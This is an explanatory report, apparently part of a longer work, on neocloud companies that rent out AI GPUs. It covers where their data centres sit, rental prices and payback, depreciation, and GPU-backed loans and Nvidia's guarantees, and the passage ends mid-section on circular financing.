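# Neoclouds and Third-Country Data Centres: How AI Compute Is Rented and Who Gets It

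## What is a neocloud, and what does its customer rent?

A neocloud is a cloud company whose main business is renting out the processors that developers use to train and run AI models. Most of these processors are graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that carry out many simple calculations at once. Nvidia makes most of them. The GPUs stay in a data centre, often in another country, and the customer sends work to them over a network. Neoclouds quote prices by the GPU-hour, the use of one GPU for one hour. CoreWeave, from New Jersey, and Nebius, from Amsterdam, are two of the best-known neoclouds.

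These data centres can be built almost anywhere with plenty of electricity and a good network connection. Many are in third countries, meaning outside both the United States and the customer's own country, and Malaysia is the leading example. This makes renting compute a foreign policy issue as well as a business one. The United States restricts the sale of advanced chips to China, but a Chinese company can rent GPUs in Malaysia without importing any chips. A US rule in force since 19 November 2026 covers this kind of remote access.

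### From chip maker to customer

A GPU passes through several companies on its way to a user. Nvidia designs and sells the chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them. Server makers such as Dell and Super Micro fit the GPUs into servers along with ordinary processors, memory and network cards, and sell the finished machines to the neocloud. According to CoreWeave's *2025 Annual Report*, the company buys through individual purchase orders and has no long-term agreement that guarantees supply. Every GPU it operated at the time came from Nvidia, because its customers' contracts specified Nvidia.

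The servers then need a building with heavy power and cooling, which the neocloud usually rents from a landlord. Putting one's own servers in a building that someone else owns and powers is called colocation. *The Infrastructure Behind AI* (2025), published by Equinix, a large data-centre landlord, lists CoreWeave, Crusoe, Denvr Dataworks, GroqCloud, Lambda and Nebius as leading neoclouds and adds that all six have a presence in Equinix buildings. At the end of 2025 CoreWeave operated 43 data centres in six countries (it counts a leased part of a building as one) and was only beginning to develop its own sites. Neoclouds that rent depend on their landlords. In a power cut they may have to wait for the landlord to start the generators, and in November 2025 CoreWeave announced delays because a landlord was late in delivering several sites.

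Neoclouds use a lot of power. According to CoreWeave's *Prospectus* of March 2025, the company was running more than 250,000 GPUs on a little over 360 megawatts at the end of 2024. That is roughly 1.4 kilowatts for each GPU and its share of the surrounding equipment, about as much as a small electric heater running continuously.

Sometimes a neocloud rents to a customer through a reseller, which finds the customer and takes a cut but owns neither the building nor the chips. In *As Neocloud GPU Demand Surges, Partners Are Winning AI Deals* (Haranas and Martin, 2026), an executive at one reseller, World Wide Technology, gives the example of a customer renting 1,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips for a year at $5 per chip per hour. The rental comes to about $45 million, and a 5 per cent cut gives the reseller a couple of million dollars.

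World Wide Technology is open about its role, but other sellers are less so. *ClusterMAX 2.0* (Nanos, Nishball and Shen, 2025), a rating of GPU clouds by the research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that the internet addresses of the machines tested at a number of smaller providers belonged to Oracle, CoreWeave or Amazon. A customer can therefore be mistaken about whose hardware it is using, and the hardware's owner may be unsure who the customer is.

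The customer at the end of the chain owns its data, its code and its model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), but none of the equipment.

### Training and inference

Customers want GPUs for two kinds of work, which need different sorts of site. The first is training, which creates a model. The model starts as a huge set of numbers with no useful content, and training adjusts those numbers over many rounds until the output is good. With a large model, thousands of GPUs share each round. In the simplest arrangement, each GPU works through its own portion of the data and calculates how the numbers should change. The GPUs then pool their results and all apply the same combined change. No GPU can start the next round until the pooled result arrives, so one slow cable or dead server can hold up all the rest.

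This is why training needs a cluster, which is a group of many GPUs, usually on one site, with a network fast enough for them to work on a single job. CoreWeave's *Prospectus* estimates that a cluster of 32,000 GPUs may need about 600 miles of fibre-optic cable and 80,000 connections. Even so, much of the GPUs' capacity goes to waste. CoreWeave puts the useful share at 35 to 45 per cent of the theoretical maximum, though it sells its own services as the remedy.

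Failures are a growing part of the problem. In Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 system, 72 GPUs in one rack work almost as a single machine. Nanos and colleagues found that one faulty component can force an operator to take the whole rack out of use. If the fault is in the central wiring, returning the rack to service takes between nine hours and several days.

Inference means using a finished model, for instance to answer a question. Each request can be handled separately by one server, or one rack for the largest models, holding a complete copy of the model. An operator can put a hundred copies in ten countries, and users get quicker replies when a copy is closer to them. CoreWeave uses its smaller sites near customers for inference and its larger ones for training, where the delay matters less.

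Training and inference largely use the same chips. CoreWeave advertises that customers can switch their capacity between the two as their needs change. A promise to use a large cluster "only for inference" therefore depends on the customer's behaviour, because the equipment can do both. However, nobody can easily turn small, scattered inference sites into one training cluster.

### Forms of rental

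A customer can rent at several levels, and at each higher level it leaves more of the work to the operator and gives up some control.

| Form of rental | What the customer gets | What the customer controls | What the operator runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare servers ("bare metal") | Whole physical servers | The operating system and all software on it | Building, power, network, repairs |
| Managed cluster | Many servers on a fast network, ready for large jobs | Its jobs, data, code and models | The same, plus job scheduling and health checks |
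| Virtual machine by the hour | A share of a server, with one or more GPUs | The software inside the virtual machine | The physical server and the software that divides it |
| Model access priced per token | Output from a model that is already running | Its prompts and a few settings | Everything, usually including the choice of models on offer |

On an ordinary cloud server, software called a hypervisor divides one physical computer into several virtual ones. A bare-metal server has no hypervisor, so the customer uses the hardware directly. The operator still controls part of the server. In CoreWeave's bare-metal servers, for example, a separate processor runs CoreWeave's control software, which handles networking and keeps customers separate from one another.

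A managed cluster suits a customer that wants to submit jobs without administering thousands of machines. The operator installs software such as Slurm, which queues training jobs and assigns GPUs to them, or Kubernetes, which keeps many copies of a program running and is common for inference. The operator also watches for failing servers and replaces them.

These categories overlap. CoreWeave builds its managed clusters on bare metal, while Nebius builds its on virtual machines. Nanos and colleagues measured performance at Nebius that matched bare metal, so a buyer cannot judge a cluster's speed from its category. Payment terms are separate from these categories. Large customers mostly reserve capacity for years and pay whether or not they use it, while smaller ones can pay as they go.

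With per-token access, the customer pays for the tokens it sends and the tokens the model returns. A token is a fragment of text, on average somewhat shorter than an English word. Some operators will also adjust an existing model to a customer's data, but the customer cannot build a new model from scratch this way and normally has no copy of the weights. With the other forms of rental, the customer brings its own code and keeps whatever model it trains. Developing a leading model therefore requires a large cluster, bare or managed, but a company that only wants to use such a model may never need to rent a GPU.

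### Neoclouds and hyperscalers

The analyst firm Gartner defines neoclouds as cloud providers built specifically for AI and other high-performance work (cited in Gibson, *Neocloud providers becoming a force in AI cloud market*, 2026). Neoclouds differ from the hyperscalers, the few very large general cloud companies, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The hyperscalers originally built their clouds around websites, databases and online shops, which run on ordinary processors, and GPUs are one of their many products.

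The definition is clear enough, but the companies do not fit it neatly. CoreWeave called itself "the AI Hyperscaler" when it went public. Microsoft competes with CoreWeave but was also its largest customer, accounting for 62 per cent of its revenue in 2024. Oracle, an old software company with a fast-growing GPU business, could go in either group. *ClusterMAX 3.0* (Nanos, Harshe and Kruse, 2026) rates Google, Oracle and Microsoft's Azure on the same scale as CoreWeave and Nebius, which makes sense for someone shopping for a cluster.

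Estimates of the number of neoclouds vary. McKinsey's *The evolution of neoclouds and their next moves* reports more than 100 worldwide, with 10 to 15 operating at meaningful scale in the United States. The SemiAnalysis market list had 323 providers by September 2026, up from 124 in October 2024, but it also includes hyperscalers and other sellers. SemiAnalysis rated only 19 of the neoclouds highly enough to give them a medal. Most of the companies on such lists are small.

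Nanos and colleagues date the word "neocloud" to October 2024, when SemiAnalysis used it in the title of a guide to the industry. By then some of the companies had been renting out GPUs for years. CoreWeave began in September 2017 as The Atlantic Crypto Corporation, which used GPUs to mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum. It took its present name in 2019 and launched its cloud platform in 2020. Others started by selling hardware or renting out GPUs for graphics and games. *Neocloud*, a history of the industry on a personal website, places Lambda's hardware shop and the gaming-rental firms in this early period.

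The business changed in the autumn of 2022. In September Ethereum switched to a system that needs no mining, which left its miners with GPUs they had no use for, and in November OpenAI released ChatGPT. CoreWeave was already renting chips for AI work before the switch, as The Block points out, so the popular story that it stumbled from crypto into AI is only partly right. Bitcoin miners entered the business through their sites. Their specialised chips are no good for AI, but their sites had large power connections, and one of the miners, Core Scientific, became a landlord to CoreWeave.

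Demand for GPUs then far exceeded supply, and the hyperscalers took most of the available chips. Nvidia nonetheless set some aside for the newcomers, according to the investment firm Activant Capital. McKinsey's explanation is that a chip maker with only a few giant customers benefits from having more buyers who compete with one another. Neither account comes from Nvidia, but CoreWeave similarly told its investors that it helps Nvidia diversify its customer base. By mid-2023 Microsoft was itself short of GPUs and signed a multibillion-dollar contract with CoreWeave.

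CoreWeave's revenue grew from $16 million in 2022 to $1.9 billion in 2024. It listed on the Nasdaq in March 2025 at $40 a share, in a $1.5 billion offering. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, it took in $3.66 billion (Dina, *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now*, 2026). The shortage that let neoclouds enter the market continues. In August 2026, CoreWeave's chief executive told analysts that its near-term capacity was "effectively sold out" (Fortune, 2026).

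### Where a chip stands, who owns it and who uses it

When a company buys a GPU and keeps it in its own building, the chip, its owner and its user are usually in the same country. Renting can put them in different countries. Nebius is a partial example. According to ABI Research, it has its headquarters in Amsterdam, new data centres in New Jersey and Microsoft as a major customer, so the owner is Dutch while the site and the user are American.

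A neocloud company, its GPUs and its customer can be in three different countries. Suppose that a Norwegian company buys 4,000 GPUs and installs them in a hall it leases near Kuala Lumpur. A drug-design firm in São Paulo rents the whole cluster for a year. Its engineers log in from Brazil, upload their data, train a model and download the result. Kuala Lumpur is about 16,000 kilometres away, so a signal takes at least 0.16 seconds to get there and back through optical fibre. That delay would be a slight nuisance in a live conversation with a model, but it makes no difference to a training run that lasts weeks.

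Which country has this computing power depends on how it is counted. A count by location assigns the 4,000 GPUs to Malaysia, and a count by owner assigns them to Norway. Brazil has the finished model but has imported no chips. Control is also divided among the three countries. The Malaysian authorities can inspect the building or order its power shut off, the Norwegian company can close the customer's account, and the Brazilian firm decides what the GPUs compute.

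Real cases are often more complicated. If the Brazilian firm had rented through a reseller in Dubai, a fourth country would be involved, and the Norwegian company might know only the reseller's name. The Norwegian company might also hold the GPUs through a Malaysian subsidiary, or belong to a parent company in another country. Some US export controls depend on where a company's ultimate parent has its headquarters.

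## How does a company earn money by renting out GPUs?

A neocloud pays for a GPU up front and earns the money back over several years by renting it out by the hour. Whether it makes a profit depends mostly on how much the GPU cost to put into service, the hourly rental price, how many hours customers pay for, and how many years the GPU can be rented at a worthwhile price. Of these, the hourly price has changed the most lately. By one measure, the price for Nvidia's B300 rose 70 per cent in the year to October 2026 and then fell 7 per cent in under a month.

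### The economics of one GPU

The B300 was Nvidia's top GPU in the autumn of 2026. The chip's price is only part of its cost, because it also needs a share of a server, the network and a building. In Berlin in October 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, put the all-in cost of AI infrastructure at about $50 billion per gigawatt, or $50 million per megawatt. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared his figure with what builders disclose, and its own range works out at $43–57 million per megawatt.

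The cost per GPU depends on how much power each one uses. We assume 2 kilowatts for each B300, including cooling and its share of the other equipment. (CoreWeave's older fleet used about 1.4 kilowatts per GPU.) A megawatt can then power 500 GPUs, and each costs about $100,000 to put into service.

Running costs include staff, repairs, electricity and, for most neoclouds, rent. McKinsey estimates that a company renting out bare servers keeps 55 to 65 per cent of its revenue after these costs, before depreciation of the equipment. At the B300's rental price in November 2025, running costs of 40 per cent of revenue would be about $14,300 a year per GPU. That is probably too high for this example, since the $100,000 already includes a building. Electricity accounts for only about $1,400 a year per GPU, assuming 2 kilowatts running all year at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour.

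The operator also pays interest. Lenders usually put up 70 to 80 per cent of the cost of GPUs, according to *Nvidia GPU Debt Backstop Unleashes the AI Project Trinity* (Nishball, Cheang and Fong, 2026), an analysis from SemiAnalysis. The first year's interest on a $75,000 loan is $4,500 at 6 per cent and $7,500 at 10 per cent.

On the other side is the rent:

yearly revenue = 8,760 × share of hours rented × price per GPU-hour

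The share of hours rented includes every hour a customer pays for, even if the customer's software leaves the chip half idle. A 90 per cent share is 7,884 of the 8,760 hours in a year. The prices below come from an index run by the startup Liquid Compute, as reported in *B300 rental prices fall as Asia’s data centres look for US buyers* (Stan, 2026). The last two columns show how long the operator takes to recover $100,000, before interest, if the price stays the same.

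| Date | Price per GPU-hour | Yearly revenue | Left after running costs | Payback, counting all revenue | Payback after running costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | $4.55 | $35,900 | $21,600 | 2.8 years | 4.6 years |
| End of October 2026 | $7.72 | $60,900 | $46,600 | 1.6 years | 2.1 years |
| 24 November 2026 | $7.19 | $56,700 | $42,400 | 1.8 years | 2.4 years |

Running costs hardly change when the rent goes up, so nearly all of an increase goes to the operator. Between November 2025 and October 2026, the cash left over after running costs more than doubled. The operator also bears nearly all of any fall in rent, and unrented hours reduce income as much as low prices do. At $4.55 an hour, a drop from 90 to 80 per cent of hours rented costs the operator about $4,000 a year per GPU. McKinsey warns that returns disappear once the share of hours rented falls below 80 per cent.

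Companies and journalists often quote much shorter payback times, but these may not count every cost. 中财网's *AI核心指标尚未亮红灯 GPU租赁需求韧性超预期* (2026), a market brief from December 2026, puts the payback at about nine months for the B200, the B300's predecessor, at a rent of $8.92 an hour. Nine months of unbroken rental at that price brings in just under $59,000, which might pay for a chip and its share of a server but leaves little for the building or running costs. Nebius estimates 19 months on contracts of one to three years, down from 22, according to ServerNews' *+571 % к выручке за год, капзатраты $40–$45 млрд* (2026). Nebius also counts revenue rather than profit, and its figure is close to the 1.8 years in the last row of the table.

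### How good are the price figures?

Unlike oil, GPU-hours have no public market price. Most rentals are private deals between two companies, and several firms try to estimate the going rate from the deals and listings they can see. Nishball and colleagues complain that very few price indexes are well built apart from SemiAnalysis's own, which it sells.

Liquid Compute, a New York startup that brokers compute and is building an exchange for it, also has a commercial interest. It says it tracks more than 200 data-centre companies. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives $10.85 for the B300 on 28 November, four days after Liquid Compute's $7.19. At $10.85, the GPU would earn about $85,500 a year instead of $56,700. Both sources show the price falling in late November, but EconoTimes' figure is about 50 per cent higher.

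Published GPU rental prices may differ partly because they measure different things. In mid-October, the H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022, rented for $2.74 an hour in an index of actual neocloud transactions. The median advertised price was higher, at $3.53 across 36 listings from 34 providers, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The length of the rental also affects the price, so an index that mixes one-week and one-year deals will move when the mix changes.

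So an index's movement over time is more reliable than its level. Liquid Compute's index rose 58 per cent in the year to 24 November. Nvidia told analysts that month that B300 rents had risen more than 60 per cent since the chip's launch, according to DoNews' *英伟达GPU租赁价普涨，B300上涨超60%，中国算力获取承压* (2026), a machine-written brief. But indexes can also show different movements. For the B200, the data firm Ornn recorded a rise from $6.38 to $8.92 over three months, while SemiAnalysis recorded only a mild rise.

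The rise followed a shortage. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) likened the search for GPUs early in the year to booking seats on the last flight out. The shortage had partly eased by late November, in part because the US rule on remote access had left Asian operators looking for customers to replace Chinese ones. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden oversupply. However, Stan cites a Taiwanese newspaper's report that new B300 orders were taking 26 to 40 weeks to arrive, a wait one would not expect if there were an oversupply.

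Falling token prices also threaten GPU rents. Many customers rent GPUs to sell a model's output by the token, and token prices fell in 2026 while GPU rents rose (Phillips, 2026, *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*). Usage grew, but growth in spending slowed sharply. These customers pay more for each GPU-hour and earn less for each token, so they have to get far more tokens out of each GPU. Better software and better models have made that possible so far. If those gains slow, customers will not be able to keep paying $7 an hour.

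### On-demand rental and take-or-pay contracts

On-demand customers pay as they go and can stop at any time. Large customers' multi-year reservations are take-or-pay contracts, which require payment even for idle GPUs. Nishball and colleagues say five years is the most common length for the large contracts behind recent construction. Many other deals last from a few months to three years.

GPUs cost much more per hour on short commitments than on long ones. Cape Fear Advisors collected yearly revenue per megawatt from company disclosures, including those of two smaller neoclouds, IREN and Nscale. The last column converts that revenue to a price per GPU-hour, again assuming 500 GPUs per megawatt.

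| Length | Deal | Yearly revenue per megawatt | Rough price per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 6 months | CoreWeave's short contracts | about $40 million | $9.10 |
| 3 years | IREN's recent contracts | over $20 million | over $4.60 |
| 5 years | IREN to Nvidia | $18.2 to $18.7 million | $4.20 to $4.30 |
| 5 years or so | Nscale's average | $13.45 million | $3.10 |
| 5 years | IREN to Microsoft | $9.7 million | $2.20 |

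This conversion is rough. The IREN–Nvidia figure, for instance, counts only the power that reaches the computers, so its true price per GPU is somewhat lower. Some of the spread must also come from signing dates, because rents were lower in 2025. But prices quoted at the same time also differ widely by contract length. In July 2026, SemiAnalysis put the GB300, a system that combines B300-generation GPUs with Nvidia's central processors, at $6.75 per GPU-hour for a one-year term and about $4.00 for a fixed six-year term.

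Huang told the Berlin audience that a gigawatt of data centre capacity could bring in $40 billion a year, enough to repay its cost in 15 months. Cape Fear Advisors notes that this matches the rates for contracts lasting a few months. On the terms of IREN's contract with Microsoft, a gigawatt would bring in less than $10 billion a year. Five years of that revenue would roughly cover construction but leave nothing for running costs. Such a deal makes sense only if the operator built for less than Huang's figure or expects to keep renting out the chips after the five years.

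An operator would accept a third of the price mainly because the customer takes over two large risks. With on-demand rental, the operator loses money if the market price drops or the GPUs sit idle. SpaceX, which now rents out AI capacity on a large scale, has had some of both problems. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Anthropic returned chips it had been renting on 90 days' notice, and SpaceX cut its rate for Nvidia's current generation from $15.50 an hour to about $11.

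Under take-or-pay, customers must pay for capacity even if they no longer want it. In early December, brokers said some AI startups were quietly trying to rent out servers they had committed to, according to The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*. The operator still runs the risk that the customer can't pay or that the capacity isn't ready on time. Nebius has had to delay some capacity in other companies' buildings, including later stages of its New Jersey project, until the first half of 2027. Its management says the customers' contracts remain in force.

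The operator also gives up the chance to profit from a shortage. A GPU committed at $4.00 an hour still earns $4.00 if the market price rises to $8.00. Nishball and colleagues calculate that an operator renting out its cluster one year at a time could earn about 41 per cent a year on its investment, if prices fall as slowly as they assume. Few operators can rent this way, because most lenders want a long contract with a large, creditworthy company before they lend.

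This is a problem for smaller customers. Companies that sell inference generally refuse to commit for more than a year because they cannot predict their sales. In mid-2026, Nishball and colleagues knew of only a few neoclouds still offering one-year terms, and some of these wanted up to the full value of the contract in advance. On the contracts Nebius signed in the third quarter of 2026 that met its criteria, customers' prepayments exceeded the full cost of the equipment, compared with 50 to 60 per cent of that cost in the second quarter.

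### How fast does a GPU lose value?

A company that buys a GPU for cash spreads the cost in its accounts over the years it expects to use the chip, rather than recording it all in the year of purchase. Accountants call this depreciation. Nebius uses five years for its computing equipment, and CoreWeave used six in its 2025 prospectus.

One year sounds like a technicality, but it can decide whether a company reports a profit. Take the B300 at $4.55 an hour, with $14,300 of running costs and $4,500 of interest. Spread over five years, the $100,000 adds a cost of $20,000 a year, and the operator reports a loss of about $2,900. Over six years it adds $16,700, and the operator reports a profit of about $400. The cash in the bank is the same in both cases. (A real operator would spread the cost of the building over a longer period than the chips.)

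A GPU may have a short useful life because Nvidia keeps bringing out better chips. A new generation does more work for the same electricity, so customers will pay less for an hour on the old one. McKinsey expects the price of a GPU-hour to fall by half or more over a typical five-year period, and concludes that operators need to recover their money within four to five years. Prices in 2025 fell roughly in line with this forecast. TrendForce reported that the rent on one Nvidia chip dropped from about $3.20 an hour early that year to $2.80, with smaller providers leading the cuts.

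Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* (September 2026) argues the opposite. Open-weight models are models whose weights anyone can download and run. Ornn calculates that the cheapest suitable open-weight model does a task for about a fifth of the cost of a comparable closed model. People who run these models themselves care about the cost per token and don't particularly need the newest chip, so they can keep using older GPUs for longer than the usual schedules assume. Ornn sells GPU price data, and its lowest cost estimates assume the hardware is always busy, which few operators manage.

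The price rise of 2026 partly supports Ornn. The H100 still rented for $2.74 an hour four years after its launch, so it was wrong to expect these chips to be nearly worthless after three. In the last week of November, its price rose while the B300's fell. According to the DoNews brief, Nvidia told analysts that customers were renewing multi-year contracts for chips of the H100's generation at twice the original price. That is hard to reconcile with $2.74 an hour unless the original contracts were very cheap, and Nvidia has an interest in persuading people that its chips hold their value.

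A shortage makes any working chip valuable, even a bad one, so depreciation depends on the rent in year five or six, when Nvidia and its competitors may have caught up with demand. The gap between short and long contract prices hints at what the market expects. Suppose an operator can charge $6.75 on a one-year contract or $4.00 on a six-year contract. If the two options are worth about the same, the rent in the remaining five years must average about $3.45, roughly half of the first year's. Long contracts are also cheaper because they are safer for the operator, so the expected fall may be smaller. Even so, the people signing them do not seem to think that 2026 prices will last, and a six-year life for the B300 remains a guess.

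### What CoreWeave and Nebius report

CoreWeave and Nebius are both growing very fast and losing money. The figures below are for the third quarter of 2026. CoreWeave's come from EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Revenue Surges 168% as Net Interest Expense Drives $709 Million Loss* (2026), and Nebius's come from ServerNews and 金融界's *股价跳水！Nebius(NBIS.US)全年营收指引不及预期、明年资本开支指引超400亿美元，难缓AI支出融资担忧* (2026).

| | CoreWeave | Nebius |
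|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $3.66 billion | $981 million |
| Growth over a year | 168% | 571% |
| Interest | $846 million (net) | $112.5 million |
| Net loss | $709 million | $37.5 million |
| Contracted revenue still to come | $132.5 billion | $38.7 billion |

At both companies, interest was larger than the loss. Before interest and a one-off charge of $49.5 million for converting some of its debt into shares, Nebius made an operating profit of $50.4 million. CoreWeave's interest expense was 23% of its revenue. Dina reports that one analyst called CoreWeave "a structurally challenged business", even as the company raised its forecast for the year. A kinder reading is that both companies are paying for equipment well before it earns anything. Nebius expects to spend $27 billion on equipment and buildings in 2026, about nine times its revenue for the year, and aims to break even before tax in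 the last quarter of 2027.

The main argument for patience is the backlog, or contracted revenue. CoreWeave's was $55.6 billion in September 2025 and $104 billion when it reported its second quarter of 2026, according to Gerut (2026), in *CoreWeave CEO Michael Intrator cites ‘sold out’ capacity*. The backlog is now about ten times the revenue the company expects for all of 2026. However, CoreWeave's results release (Business Wire, 2025) defines it to include amounts the company estimates it will receive, as well as firm contractual obligations. CoreWeave also has to build and fill the data centres before it can collect.

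The value of a neocloud's backlog depends on a small number of customers. McKinsey found that one or two customers account for more than half of revenue at some neoclouds. Microsoft accounted for more than half of CoreWeave's revenue in 2024. Meta has since become a major CoreWeave customer too, which spreads the risk a little. But a neocloud that relies on so few customers has limited power to refuse when one of them wants better terms.

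McKinsey cites reports that GPU rental earns a gross margin of 14 to 16 per cent, which is the share of revenue left after labour, power and depreciation, but before interest and head-office costs. Nebius and CoreWeave don't give exactly this number in their headline results, but those results allow a rough check. Nebius's operating profit was 5 per cent of revenue after overheads such as sales and research, so its gross margin was higher and could well have been in that range. For CoreWeave the range looks low, at least in 2025. Its adjusted operating margin in the third quarter of that year was already 16 per cent after overheads, though "adjusted" leaves out the cost of paying staff in shares. Its results looked worse a year later, when adding interest back to the net loss left about $137 million, or 4 per cent of revenue.

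In SemiAnalysis's model of a typical financed cluster, the operator keeps 14.8 per cent of revenue before tax when it borrows at 5.62 per cent, and only 5.4 per cent when it borrows at 10 per cent. Both margins are after interest, so the model's gross margin must be well above 16 per cent.

The estimates may vary so much because the margin depends heavily on the rental price. In the B300 example, with five-year depreciation and the same running costs, the gross margin is about 4 per cent at $4.55 an hour, 15 per cent at $5.10 and 40 per cent at $7.19. A range of 14 to 16 per cent is therefore believable for a particular set of contracts at 2025 prices, but it does not indicate what a neocloud earns on a GPU it rents out today. Most of CoreWeave's and Nebius's revenue still comes from contracts signed before the latest price changes, so their accounts will not fully reflect the 2026 rise or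 the November dip for some time.

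## Who pays for the chips, and who loses if demand falls?

Lenders pay for most of a neocloud's chips. The rest of the money comes from shareholders, from customers who pay in advance and sometimes from Nvidia. Lenders look mainly at the customers' contracts, so a company like CoreWeave can lose money and still borrow billions of dollars. If a large customer stopped paying, the neocloud's shareholders would lose money first, and lenders with a claim on the chips would be better protected. Investors began to worry seriously about this in October 2026, when yields on CoreWeave's bonds rose above 15 per cent.

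### How a GPU-backed loan works

In 2026 CoreWeave arranged a $3.1 billion loan to buy and install equipment for two large customers. According to CoreWeave, the borrower is a separate company, CoreWeave Financing DDTL V, LLC. The loan runs for about five and a half years at an interest rate 4.5 percentage points above SOFR, a benchmark rate for overnight borrowing in dollars.

Loans of this kind generally work like this:

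1. The neocloud signs a take-or-pay contract with a customer.
2. It sets up a subsidiary to hold the chips and the right to the customer's payments.
3. Lenders commit a total sum, and the subsidiary draws it in stages as the equipment arrives. (DDTL stands for "delayed draw term loan".) In return the lenders get a claim on both the chips and the contract.
4. Once the cluster is running, the customer pays the subsidiary. The subsidiary covers the running costs, then pays interest and repays part of the loan.
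5. Anything left over goes to the neocloud.

The separate company protects the lenders if other parts of the neocloud's business get into financial trouble, because the neocloud's other creditors cannot easily claim the chips or the customer's payments. It can also protect the neocloud. Converge Digest describes another CoreWeave loan, for $8.5 billion, as non-recourse, meaning the lenders can take the chips and the contract but have no claim on the rest of CoreWeave.

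In CoreWeave's earlier loans, the customer contracts lasted at least as long as the debt. But a $2.6 billion loan from August 2026 lasts about five years, while the contracts behind it average about three, according to Kirkland (2026), a law firm that advised CoreWeave. For roughly the last two years of the loan, the lenders are relying on CoreWeave to rent out the same GPUs again at a decent price.

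### Why the customer's credit matters more than the neocloud's

CoreWeave paid very different interest rates on an $8.5 billion loan, a $3.1 billion loan and bonds in 2026, depending on what backed each one. The law firm Latham & Watkins (2026) calls the $8.5 billion loan the first GPU-backed financing with an investment-grade rating, meaning that rating agencies consider default unlikely. The Energy Mag's *CoreWeave Lands $8.5 Billion GPU-Backed Financing in Latest AI Deal* (2026) reports that loan's interest rate, TechIntelPro reports the ratings of the $3.1 billion loan, and EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Bond Yields Rise to About 15% Amid AI Financing Scrutiny* (2026) reports the yield on the bonds.

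| Borrowing | What stands behind it | Rating | Interest rate at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| $8.5 billion loan, March | Chips and a customer contract | A3 and A (low), investment grade | SOFR + 2.25 points, or about 5.9% fixed |
| $3.1 billion loan | Chips and contracts with two large customers rated below investment grade | Ba2 and BB+, just below investment grade | SOFR + 4.5 points |
| Bonds sold in June | CoreWeave's general promise to pay | Below investment grade | 9.675% |

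CoreWeave runs the equipment in all three cases. The two loans differ mainly in their customers, and the weaker customers add 2.25 percentage points to the interest rate, or about $70 million a year on $3.1 billion. Because the contracts are take-or-pay, the lender mainly cares whether the customer can pay. The neocloud's performance still matters, since a customer may be able to refuse payment if the cluster arrives late or doesn't work. But if CoreWeave failed, another company could in principle take over the cluster and collect from the same customer.

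A neocloud with weak credit can also have a stronger company guarantee its payments. Fluidstack, a British AI cloud startup, rents data centres from two Bitcoin miners, TeraWulf and Cipher Mining. The miners need loans to convert their sites, and lenders would hesitate to rely on a startup to pay rent for ten years or more. Google therefore promised to cover part of the rent if Fluidstack doesn't pay.

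| Site owner | Rent due over the initial term | Google's guarantee | What Google received |
|---|---|---|---|
| TeraWulf | $6.7 billion over 10 years | $3.2 billion | Warrants for about 14% of TeraWulf |
| Cipher Mining (Texas) | About $3 billion over 10 years | $1.4 billion | Warrants for about 5.4% of Cipher |
| TeraWulf joint venture (Texas) | $9.5 billion over 25 years | $1.3 billion | Not announced with the deal |

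The TeraWulf figures come from Paul, Weiss, the law firm that advised TeraWulf, and the Cipher figures from Davis Polk's *Cipher Mining 168 MW, 10-year AI hosting agreement with Fluidstack*. The warrants, which are rights to buy shares at a set price, gave Google a chance to profit from the two miners without paying for construction. Its guarantees total $5.9 billion, and on the ten-year leases they cover a little under half of the rent. This is probably enough to repay most of the landlords' construction loans, since the guarantees are meant to support that debt, but a landlord could still lose much of its expected profit.

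### Nvidia as supplier, investor, customer and guarantor

Nvidia makes similar promises on a much larger scale, and it also sells the chips. Its data-centre sales were $107.6 billion in the quarter to October 2026. Hyperscalers accounted for $60.1 billion of this, and AI clouds, industry and other businesses for $47.5 billion, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). The second group's purchases nearly tripled in a year.

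| Nvidia's role | Arrangement | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Sales to AI clouds, industry and other businesses in one quarter | $47.5 billion |
| Investor | Stakes bought or agreed in AI cloud companies | Over $7 billion |
| Customer | Commitments to rent cloud capacity | $29 billion |
| Buyer of unsold capacity | Agreement with CoreWeave until April 2032 | $6.3 billion at signing |
| Guarantor for neoclouds | Leases on their data centres | Up to $3.5 billion |
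| Guarantor for OpenAI | Leases on a campus in Ohio | Up to $105 billion |

The $29 billion figure comes from Hudson Labs' summary of Nvidia's filing for the July quarter and is more than double the amount a year earlier. CoreWeave disclosed the agreement on unsold capacity in September 2025. It requires Nvidia to buy certain capacity that CoreWeave cannot sell to customers, so Nvidia bears part of the risk of empty data centres. The amounts in the table may partly overlap.

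Nvidia gives two kinds of guarantee, according to its finance chief, Colette Kress, quoted by Jon Peddie Research. If a neocloud defaults on its lease, Nvidia covers the payments on the land, power and building. The Ohio guarantee supports OpenAI's 20-year leases. It takes effect in phases as the data centres become ready, starting in Nvidia's 2029 financial year, and shrinks as OpenAI pays its rent. By November, Nvidia's guarantees had grown to $118 billion, according to International Business Times' *Nvidia's AI Financing Guarantees Hit $118 Billion* (2026).

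These numbers can make neoclouds look better protected than they are. The Information's *Nvidia Has Put More Than $170 Billion on the Line for Neoclouds* compares Nvidia to a central bank for these companies. According to Parekh, the total combines up to $164.5 billion in guarantees and other commitments with the $7 billion of investments. Most of that must be the Ohio guarantee, which supports a single AI developer. A small neocloud cannot count on help from Nvidia, which Kress said would remain selective.

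### Is this circular financing?

Critics call these arrangements circular because Nvidia buys shares in a neocloud, the neocloud spends the money on Nvidia's chips, and Nvidia reports a sale. If loans also cover 75 per cent of equipment costs, each dollar Nvidia invests can support four dollars of purchases.

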